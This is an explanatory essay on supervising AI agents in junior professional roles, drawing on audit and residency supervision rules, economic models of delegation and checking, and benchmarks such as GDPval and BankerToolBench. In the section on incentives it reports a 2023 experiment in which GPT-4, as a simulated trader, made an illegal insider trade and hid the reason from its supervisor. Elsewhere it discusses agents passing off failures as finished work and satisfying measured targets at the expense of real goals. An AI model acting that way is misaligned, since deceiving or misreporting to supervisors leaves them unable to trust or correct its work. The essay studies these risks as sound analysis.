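# Supervising AI systems deployed in junior professional roles

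## What supervising junior staff involves, and what it takes for granted

Banks, law firms, consultancies and software companies now give AI systems work that analysts, associates and junior engineers used to do, and more senior people receive the results. In one pilot at IBM Research, AI agents extracted clauses from thousands of regulatory policy documents, compared jurisdictions and gave analysts a matrix of results to review. Brodsky writes in *When the AI agent joins the org chart* that the task took hours instead of weeks. IBM published the article, so the time saving is a vendor's claim.

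An analyst who opens such a matrix has not read the documents behind it. She has to decide how much of it to check and whether to rely on it, and she is responsible for any mistakes she passes on. A manager reviewing a trainee's draft is in much the same position, and the professions have developed detailed arrangements for it. These arrangements apply to junior roles, meaning posts whose holders do defined professional tasks that a more senior person, the supervisor, assigns, checks and answers for. How well the arrangements suit an AI system depends on what they assume about the junior.

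### AI models, AI agents and the work they receive

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most models used in professional work are language models, which take in text and produce text. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, with limited human input. For example, an agent writing a credit memo (a bank's written case for or against a loan) might search for the borrower's accounts, copy the figures into a spreadsheet, calculate financial ratios and draft the text.

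To do this, a model needs other software to supply the instructions and documents, run the searches and calculations it requests, store the results of earlier steps and limit which files and systems the agent can reach. Two firms can therefore use the same model and have agents of quite different quality. The developer is the company that builds an AI system. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work, and it normally employs the supervisor.

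Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent gets right in one attempt, and pass^8 is the share it gets right in all eight attempts. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt would score 90% on pass@1 but only about 43% on pass^8. Many professional tasks have no single right answer, so expert graders compare the AI system's work with a professional's. The win-or-tie rate is the share of tasks on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

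Banks already have quite specific tasks for AI agents. Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic released agents in May 2026 for pitchbooks (the slide decks bankers use to seek business), credit memos, client identity checks and statement audits. Goldman Sachs teamed up with Anthropic to automate transaction accounting and client vetting. At UBS, agents send financial advisers thousands of alerts a day and can execute a trade once the adviser approves it. BNY assigns tasks to "digital employees" that have logins and human managers. In a KPMG survey of June 2026, 51% of banks were piloting AI agents, though a pilot may involve very little real work. Outside banking, Brodsky describes agents at IBM that match applicants' résumés to job descriptions and scan contracts for compliance risks, while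 people make the final decisions.

### The four functions of a supervisor

Supervising a junior means assigning work within the person's competence, checking it, teaching, and answering for the result. Auditing is a good example because a regulator has written much of this down. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. Its standard *AS 1201* sets out how the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit, should supervise the team.

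When assigning work, the partner has to tell team members the objectives, nature, timing and extent of the procedures they will perform, and anything about the company that could affect the results, including possible accounting problems. An auditor about to test sales invoices should know, for example, that the company changed its billing system mid-year.

Supervisors check work by reviewing it after it is finished and before anyone uses it. Under AS 1201, the reviewer evaluates whether the team member performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The review must be complete before the firm releases its report. Other team members may do part of it, but the partner must personally look at enough of the documentation to assess the significant findings and judgements.

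Under AS 1201, assistance from others on an audit "does not replace or reduce the engagement partner's responsibility". The usual mark of this responsibility is sign-off, by which a named person accepts responsibility for a piece of work. The same principle holds when supervision has several layers, so if one outside audit firm supervises another, the lead auditor has to evaluate how well it did so. Lawyers also have duties to supervise the people who work for them.

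AS 1201 contains no duty to teach. Medicine is the better guide to teaching, since hospitals supervise residents, doctors in specialty training after medical school, partly so that they will eventually not need supervision. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), the rules of the US body that accredits residency programmes, give supervision two purposes: safe care for today's patients, and the skills a resident needs to practise alone. The attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient, remains ultimately responsible throughout.

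These two purposes can conflict. In *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training*, ten Cate, Hart and colleagues warn that a supervisor who withholds too much trust may hamper the trainee's development. A supervisor may therefore let a resident do a task the supervisor would do faster and better, because the practice will make the resident more useful next year.

### How professions decide the amount of supervision

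No supervisor has time to review everything with the same care. Under AS 1201, the partner sets the extent of supervision by the size and complexity of the company, the nature of each person's work, the risk of material misstatement (an error in the accounts large enough to matter to investors), and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. When a first-year auditor compares bank balances with the bank's own confirmations, the partner may need only a quick look at the work. If the same person estimates how many of a lender's loans will default, the partner should review the work much more closely, because the task requires judgement and an error could be large.

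How much supervision is needed also affects who plans the work. When a lead auditor uses another firm, that firm normally describes the procedures it intends to perform, and the lead auditor reviews the description. The PCAOB notes that as the necessary supervision increases, the lead auditor may have to decide on the procedures itself.

AS 1201 also covers specialists, such as valuation experts, whose skill lies outside accounting and whose work the auditor may be unable to redo. The auditor compares the specialist's findings with other evidence and with what the audit team knows about the company. If the findings conflict with either, or if the specialist has no reasonable basis for an important assumption, more work is required. A supervisor can therefore check work she could not have produced if she has something independent to compare it with.

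Residency programmes use three levels of supervision defined by ACGME. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is in the room for the key parts of the patient encounter or monitors it remotely in real time. Under indirect supervision, the physician is not watching but is immediately available for guidance and can step in to supervise directly. Under oversight, the physician reviews the resident's work and gives feedback after the patient has received care.

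First-year residents start under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision depends on the resident's training and ability and on how complex and urgent the patient's condition is, so a difficult case can bring an experienced resident back under closer supervision. In September, ACGME (2026) posted for comment a proposed revision that would take effect in July 2028. It would keep the three levels of supervision and require each programme to define in a written policy when direct supervision is necessary.

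The levels differ in when the supervisor can catch a mistake. A physician in the room can stop a mistake before it does harm, while a physician who provides oversight learns of it afterwards. Office review falls somewhere between, because the supervisor sees only finished work but a draft contract can be held until it is reviewed. The levels also differ in how much of the supervisor's time they take. Direct supervision occupies a senior person for the whole task, which keeps the span of control (the number of workers or agents one supervisor can oversee) very small.

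It is harder to decide what a resident must show to move from one level to the next. Olle ten Cate, who studies medical education at University Medical Center Utrecht, proposed deciding this task by task. An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown the competence for it. *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities* (ten Cate, 2013) presents EPAs as a way for faculty to base the level of supervision on competence. *Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) gives examples such as performing a lumbar puncture in a child or chairing a meeting with the family of a patient in rehabilitation.

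For each activity, the supervisor asks whether the trainee can do it without supervision and, if not, why not. The supervisor records the answer on a five-level scale. At level 1 the trainee may be present and observe, at level 3 the trainee may act under indirect supervision, and at level 5 the trainee is ready to supervise others. Each move up the scale is an entrustment, which means the supervisor has watched the trainee do a specific task and now permits them to do it with less supervision. Unlike an exam mark, an entrustment gives the trainee a right to act, and patients bear the risk if the supervisor's judgement was wrong.

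A full description of an EPA limits that right. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, an occupational therapy paper, gives an eight-part description that includes the potential risks if the trainee fails and an expiration date for the permission.

Most entrustment is much less formal. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes a physician whose senior medical student is about to take the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The physician can sit in, or wait outside and judge from the student's summary whether the student asked the right questions. The choice is harder if the patient is a 49-year-old man who also has chest pain. Supervisors make such decisions daily, often implicitly and under pressure to get through the work.

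*Ward rounds in internal medicine*, which tests a checklist for observing trainees, reports no known gold standard for when to entrust a task and finds that clear boundaries between levels of entrustment are rare. The medical system is explicit about what a supervisor should consider, but deciding whether to entrust a task still means judging a person.

### Six assumptions about the junior

Researchers have tried to establish what that judgement rests on. A 1995 framework by Mayer and colleagues, which ICENet Blog's *An act of trust* (2026) applies to health care, reduces trustworthiness in any delegation to ability, benevolence and integrity. In a 2008 study of medical supervisors, described in ICE Blog's *Helping Students Grapple with Mixed Messages*, Tara Kennedy found that four features mattered: knowledge and skill, awareness of one's limits, conscientiousness and truthfulness. *The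 ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) drew five features from 13 publications: capability, integrity, reliability, humility and agency.

This summary of supervisors' views is evidence of what they look for, but it can't show whether trainees with these qualities make fewer mistakes. The lists overlap heavily and fit the written rules in auditing and medicine. Together they suggest six assumptions that supervisors usually make about a human junior, some explicit in the rules and others only implied by the way people work.

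1. Competence on one task predicts competence on similar tasks. Without this, watching someone work would give no guide to the future. The forms that supervisors fill in depend on it directly. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors say how far they would trust the student with the same skill at the next patient encounter, on the strength of what they have already observed. EPAs keep the assumption modest by tying trust to a narrow activity, but even a narrow activity covers many patients whom the supervisor has not seen. A supervisor also has to know which tasks count as similar, and for human juniors experience usually supplies the answer.

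2. Juniors know when they are stuck and say so. Passing a case to a supervisor because the worker cannot or may not settle it is called escalation, and indirect supervision would be unsafe without it. ACGME expects every resident to know the limits of their authority, and programmes must set guidelines for when to contact a supervisor. Some programmes make this very concrete: University of Minnesota's *Supervision Policy* refers to a "When to Call the Attending" card for its surgical intensive care unit. In auditing the partner must direct the team to bring significant issues forward, and team members have a responsibility to raise their own disagreements and concerns. A card or an instruction can cover only the situations that its author foresaw. For the rest, the supervisor relies on the junior to notice that something is wrong.

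3. Errors differ from person to person. Neither AS 1201 nor the residency rules state this, and it is an inference from how firms organise work. When twenty associates review contracts, a manager expects one associate's misreading of a clause to spoil that associate's contracts and leave the others sound. A second reader is useful for the same reason. Suppose that two people each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one error in a hundred gets past both of them, but if they have exactly the same blind spot the figure stays at one in ten.

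4. Juniors learn from correction. The revision that ACGME proposes has faculty observe residents directly and give frequent feedback, in order to reinforce good work and correct deficiencies, with more of it for residents who are struggling. Receptiveness to feedback is part of what ten Cate and Chen call humility. The assumption matters for cost as well as quality. An hour that a supervisor spends on explaining a mistake is worth more than the corrected document if the junior does not repeat the mistake, and supervision should then become cheaper as the months pass.

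5. Sanctions and reputation move them. A junior who cuts corners risks a bad assessment, a lost promotion or the end of a career, and the supervisor counts on the junior to care about that. ACGME lists the formal sanctions in its provisions on due process: a programme can suspend or dismiss a resident, or decline to promote or reappoint one. Its rules also hold that every physician shares in the accountability for care, even though the attending physician is ultimately responsible. The research on entrustment offers only indirect support here. Supervisors in those studies value trainees who are accountable and conscientious, which may owe as much to character as to fear of the consequences.

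6. Juniors can explain what they did. A supervisor who was not present has to reconstruct the work from the file and from the junior's account of it, like the physician who waits outside and listens to the student's summary. PCAOB makes the reviewer check that the team documented its work, and an outside audit firm must affirm in writing whether it followed instructions and give its reasons where it did not. Such an account is useful only if it is true. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, which introduces EPAs to the training of medical physicists, accordingly includes in entrustment whether the trainee will present results honestly and own up to mistakes.

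## Economic theory: when delegating to an AI system pays after the cost of checking

A supervisor's time is often the most expensive part of delegation, and economists have modelled how firms should use it. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model of knowledge hierarchies, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the exceptions to someone who knows more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extends the model to AI agents. The model's short formula for the span of control holds only if workers know when they are stuck and say so.

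### How many workers one supervisor can oversee

Each worker spends a working period on one task, and each task poses a problem of unknown difficulty. The worker solves a share z of these problems alone. On the rest the worker asks the supervisor, who spends h of a period on each question whether or not she knows the answer. A team of n workers asks n(1 − z) questions on average, so for a fully occupied supervisor

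h × n × (1 − z) = 1, which gives n = 1 / (h(1 − z)).

If h = 0.5 and z = 0.8, each worker gets stuck on one task in five, and each question takes half a period of the supervisor's time. One worker therefore uses a tenth of her time, so she can oversee ten.

The following illustration is not part of Garicano's model. Suppose the workers are AI agents that also solve 80% of problems but hand in their failures as if they were finished work. The supervisor can't tell good outputs from bad without reading them, so she spends 0.2 of her time reading each one and still spends 0.5 on every failure. Each agent now takes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 of her time, so she can oversee about three.

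The gap widens as the agents improve:

| Share of problems solved (z) | Span if workers flag failures | Span if the supervisor must read everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 4.9 |

If reading one agent's work takes a fifth of a supervisor's time, the supervisor can oversee at most five agents, however good the agents become. To oversee more, the supervisor has to read faster or find a safe way to read only part of the work.

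A firm could also get a large span by accident. If the agents flag only half of their failures and the supervisor deals only with those, she gets half as many questions and her span doubles to twenty. Two of the twenty outputs are then wrong and unchecked. A low escalation rate may mean that an agent is competent, or only that it rarely reports its failures.

Garicano's formula leaves out this problem because it assumes that workers always recognise failure and that a failed task produces nothing rather than something harmful. A deployer could test whether an agent recognises its failures by having people check a random sample of the outputs it did not escalate. The deployer would also need to count unnecessary questions, since an agent that escalates everything saves no time.

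### When trying the AI first saves time

The span of control describes a whole team. For a single task, the supervisor can compare doing the work herself with trying the AI first. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, give a formula for this. An expert asks the AI for the work, reviews it, and does the task herself if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

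M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the AI's time, R the review time, w the chance that the work is acceptable and H the time the person needs to do the task. The expert pays R on every attempt, including the useless ones. Trying the AI first saves time when the total is less than H, and rearranging gives the break-even point:

w > (M + R) / H.

On the benchmark's 220 public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the comparison, was 90 times faster than the experts, so its M was about 4.5 minutes. The break-even w is (109 + 4.5)/404, or 28%. This agrees with the published results, in which the older o4-mini had a w of 29% and was almost exactly level with an unaided expert.

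In this example, review takes up 96% of the time before any rework, so doubling the reviewer's speed would save almost an hour, compared with about two minutes from doubling the model's speed.

The expert could also ask the AI again instead of taking over. If she keeps trying until the work is acceptable, the expected time is (M + R)/w, and the break-even point stays the same. Retrying increases the gain above that point and the loss below it. In the results, retrying with GPT-5 raised the speed from 1.12 to 1.39 times that of an unaided expert. With GPT-4o, an older model well below break-even, it lowered the speed from 0.87 to 0.46 times.

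The formula from Patwardhan and colleagues assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. If a model misreads the same clause each time, the expert spends time on another review only to find the same mistake, and the formula overstates the savings from delegating. Patwardhan and colleagues think it understates them, because a professional would correct the instructions after a failure and review faster with practice.

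The value of w also depends on what counts as acceptable. The calculation counts work toward w only if graders preferred it to the human expert's. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". For a supervisor who would use such work, w is higher than in the calculation.

Other omissions favour the AI. The benchmark tasks came with full instructions, which someone had to write. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, particularly at working out the context. An office's calculation should also include the time spent briefing the AI.

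For a manager, the alternative to an AI's draft is often a junior's draft, which she would also have to review. If the two reviews take equally long, R cancels out of the comparison. But a rejected draft usually goes back to the junior, whereas in the formula the expert redoes the AI's work herself.

### Adding the errors that review misses

The formula assumes that review is perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Their graders judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs would be catastrophic in real use, for example by recommending fraud. GPT-5 saved an average of about $54 a task, on work that would have cost $361. A single missed error costing $5,400 would therefore cancel the savings from 100 tasks.

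To include such errors, let m be the share of unacceptable outputs that the reviewer misses, and L the loss from each one, expressed in minutes of work. The expected cost becomes

M + R + (1 − w) × [(1 − m)H + mL].

A reviewer who misses an error avoids redoing the work but incurs the loss the error causes. In an invented example, an analyst needs 240 minutes to write a credit memo. An AI agent drafts it in 5 minutes, review takes 60 minutes, and 60% of drafts are acceptable. With perfect review, and with the analyst rewriting rejected drafts from scratch, using the AI takes 161 minutes on average and saves 79 minutes.

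Now suppose the reviewer misses one bad draft in ten, and each missed error does damage equivalent to 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of work. Including that damage, the AI route averages 271 minutes per memo, so the analyst should write the memo herself. But if 2% of her own memos contain an equally damaging error, her average rises to 300 minutes. The AI route's average rises too, because she can make errors in the memos she redoes, but it is again slightly lower than hers.

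| What the calculation includes | Analyst alone | AI first | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect review | 240 | 161 | 27% |
| Errors missed in review | 240 | 271 | 66% |
| Missed errors and the analyst's own errors | 300 | 293 | 59% |

The agent is equally good in all three rows. A firm that measures only how often it accepts the agent's work can't tell which row it is in.

The same arithmetic shows how much review is worth doing. Suppose that, in the middle row, ten more minutes of review would cut the share of errors missed from 10% to 5%. This would save 0.4 × 0.05 × (3,000 − 240), or about 55 minutes, so the extra review would be worthwhile. If a missed error meant a loss of only 300 minutes, the extra ten minutes of review would save only about one minute.

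A firm can get M and R from its records and estimate w from how often reviewers accept the work. The missed share m is much harder to estimate because unnoticed errors go unrecorded. The firm could estimate it by planting known errors in the work or having a second person recheck a random sample. L is the hardest to estimate when losses are rare and large, because a firm could run an agent for years without seeing one.

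### AI as worker and AI as adviser

In these calculations, the AI does the work and a person checks it. Ide and Talamàs also consider the reverse, where a person does the work and asks the AI for help. In their model, an autonomous AI can do the work or advise, while a non-autonomous AI can only advise. They assume that all AI agents have the same knowledge and that computing power is plentiful enough that human time is the limiting resource.

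When AI agents do the work, the supervisor's expertise becomes more valuable. Without a supervisor, ten agents that each solve 80% of problems produce eight units of output. They produce nine with a supervisor who can solve 90% of problems, and nine and a half with one who can solve 95%. The second supervisor can solve five percentage points more problems than the first and adds 1.5 units instead of 1, a 50% larger contribution.

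The effect on people depends on how good the AI is. If its knowledge is at the level of today's workers, the most knowledgeable supervisors switch to overseeing AI agents, and some of the better human workers become supervisors. Those who remain workers take their questions to less knowledgeable supervisors than before, and they produce less. Ide and Talamàs cite what they call anecdotal evidence from Beane and Anthony's research on investment banks, where junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over work they had shared.

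If the AI instead knows as much as today's supervisors, it can answer questions from the least knowledgeable workers, and some human supervisors go back to routine work. An AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable most, because it assists them without competing for their jobs. But total output is lower because firms can't use spare computing power to do more work.

The distinction between AI that advises and AI that works alone may explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. In several studies of AI assistants, less skilled people gained most, including in a customer support centre where the AI suggested replies to staff. Other research found that postings for entry-level office jobs fell after the release of ChatGPT. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the assistants were advisers, while employers expected AI to act as a basic worker. Results from studies of AI assistants are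 therefore weak evidence about agents that work alone.

In the model, no firm uses AI agents both as workers and as supervisors, because an AI supervisor can solve only the problems that the AI worker could already solve. This extreme case of a shared blind spot follows from the assumptions that every firm uses the same AI and that problems lie on a single scale of difficulty, so anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve all the easier ones.

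The single scale is probably the model's weakest assumption for supervision. An agent may handle a complicated tax question and then copy the wrong figure from a table. The supervisor couldn't use the agent's average success rate to decide where to look for such errors. Researchers could test this assumption by checking whether AI agents fail mainly on the tasks that people find hard. They could test for the common blind spot by giving the same tasks to several AI models and counting how often the models make the same mistake.

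### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around the cost of checking. Every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify:

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a piece of work is good. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reports some errors within milliseconds. Finding out whether a venture capital investment was sound may take years, and whoever approved it carries the risk until then. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can foresee how a decision is likely to turn out.

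Experienced people also cost more. If a reviewer with twice the experience checks work in half the time but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues call this a potential "verification cost disease", which matters for firms that plan to have a few very senior people review everything.

In the model, a task is safe to automate only if the agent costs less than a human worker and checking its work costs less than the firm can justify spending on the task. Matching payments to invoices probably meets both conditions. Forecasting which ten-year loans will default may meet only the first, because an agent can produce the forecast cheaply but the bank may wait years to learn whether it was right.

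Firms may automate such tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the losses. In the credit memo example, if each missed error counts as a loss of 3,000 minutes and the analyst's own mistakes are ignored, the AI route totals about 271 minutes, which is more than the analyst's total. If the bank bears only a tenth of each loss and its customers or investors bear the rest, the bank's share of that total is about 163 minutes. The bank then gains by using the agent, even though the total for everyone is higher than with the analyst.

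Firms might use one AI system to check another because human reviewers are scarce. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots. The seriousness of the problem depends on how much the systems' errors overlap, which can't be determined from theory.

The paper's wider claim is that AI agents' ability to do work will grow faster than people's ability to check it. The figures from *GDPval* are consistent with the starting point, since review took far longer than the AI's own work. But the claim is partly true by definition. When a machine can do a check reliably, such as running a test on a piece of code, the paper's economic model reclassifies that check as ordinary work. "Verification" then covers only the checks that still need a person, and that amount could shrink. The paper itself recommends that firms invest in tools that let experts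 see problems without repeating the work. Records of review time per accepted piece of work over several generations of AI models would test the claim. If review time falls about as fast as the cost of the AI's work, the predicted shortage of checking will not appear.

### Why pay and careers do not discipline an AI agent

Economists usually treat delegation as a problem of conflicting interests. A junior may want to go home early when the firm wants a contract read carefully, and pay helps align their interests. Bengt Holmström showed that careers can have a similar effect without any bonus. Employers can't observe a junior's ability directly, so they infer it from results, and a junior who does good work now can expect better offers later. This incentive is strongest at the start of a career, when employers know least about the person, which may be one reason firms can trust juniors with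 tedious work.

An AI agent earns no wage and receives no job offers. A deployer can stop using a bad agent, but that possibility doesn't motivate the agent to be careful the way the risk of dismissal motivates an associate. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the economic language of delegation applies to AI agents, but its assumption that the two parties' interests diverge does not. In their view, the danger is that training has given the agent dispositions that differ from what the supervisor wants, or that its behaviour drifts. Human juniors also absorb a firm's purposes from colleagues and conversation, which an agent can't reliably do.

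Developers do use rewards to train AI models, and Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. Catalini and colleagues expect the same of AI agents, which may satisfy what the firm measures at the expense of what it wants. They cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulated firm, made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason from its supervisor, even though it had no career to protect.

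Baum and colleagues propose that the supervisor set out rules, limits, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, declining minor requests and passing on sensitive ones. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and a monthly review would come too late to prevent a breach of confidence. The leader therefore defines in advance what is confidential and which messages must reach her, then reads the logs and revises the rules. She remains morally answerable for what the agent does, even when she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions.

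Such rules, like the residents' call cards, cover only what their author foresaw. A rule to escalate when uncertain helps only if the agent is more uncertain when it is wrong. Supervisors could test this by comparing the agent's error rate on cases it escalates with its error rate on those it doesn't.

Incentives can still work on the people around the agent. The developer wants to keep its customers, and a contract can make it pay for some failures. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete on their willingness to insure the results of AI work. The supervisor has career incentives too, but these can make her checking worse. If the firm counts how many files she approves and can't see how carefully she reads them, Holmström and Milgrom's result predicts that she will rush.

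In a 2020 model by Susan Athey and co-authors, which Catalini and colleagues describe, people also put less effort into finding things out when an AI usually makes the decision. An organisation may then do better to leave the decision with a person, even if the AI predicts more accurately. An experiment could test both predictions by planting errors in AI work and varying whether the firm pays reviewers for the files they finish or the errors they find.

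### Who will train the next supervisors

Every calculation so far takes the supply of competent supervisors as given. Firms produce these supervisors by employing juniors, and have a reason to do so only while junior work helps pay for the training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano explains how firms recover that expense. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for general skills because a rival can hire the worker once trained. Law firms get round this by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The associate accepts lower pay in exchange for learning, and the firm recovers its costs before the associate can leave.

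*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models what happens when AI does the routine part of this work. The model assumes that trainees can't afford to pay for their training up front and can't credibly promise to pay later (Kellogg Insight, *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, 2026). AI has two opposite effects. Trainees can no longer exchange the simplest work for training, so they must reach a higher level of skill to be useful. But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which leaves the trainee with more to learn and the firm with more to gain.

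The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If this ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI. If it is below e, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may make training collapse.

A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid for T years and then earns Y a year. A trainee who can already produce y a year could leave and earn y. At a discount rate r, the trainee stays only while y is no more than Y × e^(−r × years left). The firm therefore teaches gradually, holding some knowledge back, and keeps what the trainee produces. Its profit, valued at the start, is T × Y × e^(−rT), which is highest when T = 1/r. With training of that length, the trainee's output starts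 at Y/e, about 37% of a graduate's.

If the AI alone produces less than 37% of what a graduate does, it replaces only work below the trainee's starting level, and the firm need not change its training plan. If it produces more, the trainee must start at a higher level and has less left to learn. With a discount rate of 20%, training lasts five years when the AI is below the 37% mark, about three and a half years when it produces half as much as a graduate, and just over one year when it produces 80% as much. At 80%, the firm's profit from training has fallen by roughly half. A rise in graduates' own productivity would offset some or all of this.

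Catalini and colleagues call a related problem the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, expertise fades unless people renew it through a combination of education and practice. If the two matter equally, cutting practice to a quarter of its previous level halves the flow of new expertise, even if education is unchanged. Realistic simulations could replace some of the lost practice, but they would not solve the financing problem, because no client pays for a simulated contract review.

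Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that automating entry-level work can raise output immediately but reduce later growth, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. This happens when novices end up learning from less productive experts. Ide notes that Garicano and Rayo study a single expert and novice, whereas his model covers how novices are distributed across all the experts in an economy.

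Employment data give these models some support. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) cites payroll and vacancy data showing sharp declines in junior roles exposed to AI since 2022, while older workers gained. It also cites a study finding that firms adopting AI reduced junior employment mainly by hiring more slowly, and promoted more of their existing staff. These findings fit the apprenticeship model, but also a simpler explanation in which firms need fewer people for routine tasks and training plays no part.

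A sharper test, as Kellogg Insight suggests, would measure the ratio of what trained professionals produce with AI to what the AI produces alone. The theory predicts that firms will shorten their training or stop hiring trainees where that ratio is low, but not where it is high. It will take longer to find out whether the supply of supervisors falls, because researchers would have to follow people who began their careers with little routine work and see, some years later, how many errors they catch when reviewing the work of others.

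Possible remedies mostly change who pays for training. Kellogg Insight mentions public grants or loans, contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for longer, and university courses that prepare students to start above the level of the AI. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs for some certified training, according to Silicon Continent. A firm that keeps junior posts to train people could count part of their cost as an investment in future reviewers, but Becker's objection still applies because a competitor may hire those reviewers.

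## Benchmarks: how well AI systems do entry-level tasks

Whether delegating work to an AI system pays off for a firm, after the cost of review, depends heavily on how often the work is acceptable. Benchmarks are the main public source for that share. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the same model 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Both figures compare the model's work with a professional's, but the tasks and the standards of success are very different.

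### Office tasks with a complete brief

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues picked the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, and within them 44 well-paid occupations whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The average task takes a person seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a client. The agent receives the request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to look up the World Health Organization standards that the quote must meet.

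On the 220 public tasks, experts in the same occupation compared two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a professional and one from an AI model, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, since models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who graded the same pair agreed 71% of the time, so a single verdict is noisy, although each model's score averages many verdicts.

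When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 71%, with 50 points from wins and 21 from ties. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, have no GDPval score.

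OpenAI built the benchmark and sells several of the models on it, so an independent repeat with human graders would be valuable. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, but it uses an AI judge to compare two models' work on the 220 public tasks. The results are converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1606, nearly 150 points above GPT-5.2, which implies that it would win about 70% of their direct comparisons. The ranking includes no human work, so a model's position in it doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than a professional.

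Some features of GDPval probably raise the scores. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need private data, proprietary software or conversation with other people. Brand and Burnham point out that about 5% of the tasks are written as if an earlier date were the present, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model with web access can look up what happened after that date, which the professional who did the original task may not have known.

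A win-or-tie rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing work is. In Patwardhan and colleagues' follow-up review of GPT-5's losing work, about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", meaning unfit for use. In another 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and thought the AI's work was better. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of all its outputs were unfit for use by this measure.

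OpenAI's newer table has no severity ratings, so the drop in losses since GPT-5 could have come mainly from work that was already usable, such as reports with untidy formatting, and the rate of dangerous mistakes could have changed much less. Formatting was a large part of the early problem. Graders recorded factual errors in only 2 to 3% of the four leading models' outputs. They more often preferred the human version because the model had left out something the instructions required or had broken the layout.

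### Whole assignments in investment banking

Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *BankerToolBench* from work that bankers had done for their seniors. They surveyed 193 bankers about what juniors do and used the answers to set the mix of tasks. The people who wrote the tasks needed at least two years' experience in investment banking. They then did each task themselves, taking five hours on average and up to 21.

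One type of task is to model a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money. The agent has to find the company's accounts, project its earnings, decide how to arrange the debt, calculate the investors' return and present everything in a workbook that a senior banker could check. It can search company filings and a market data service, much as a banker would. Many tasks require several files, and the figures in the slides must match those in the spreadsheet.

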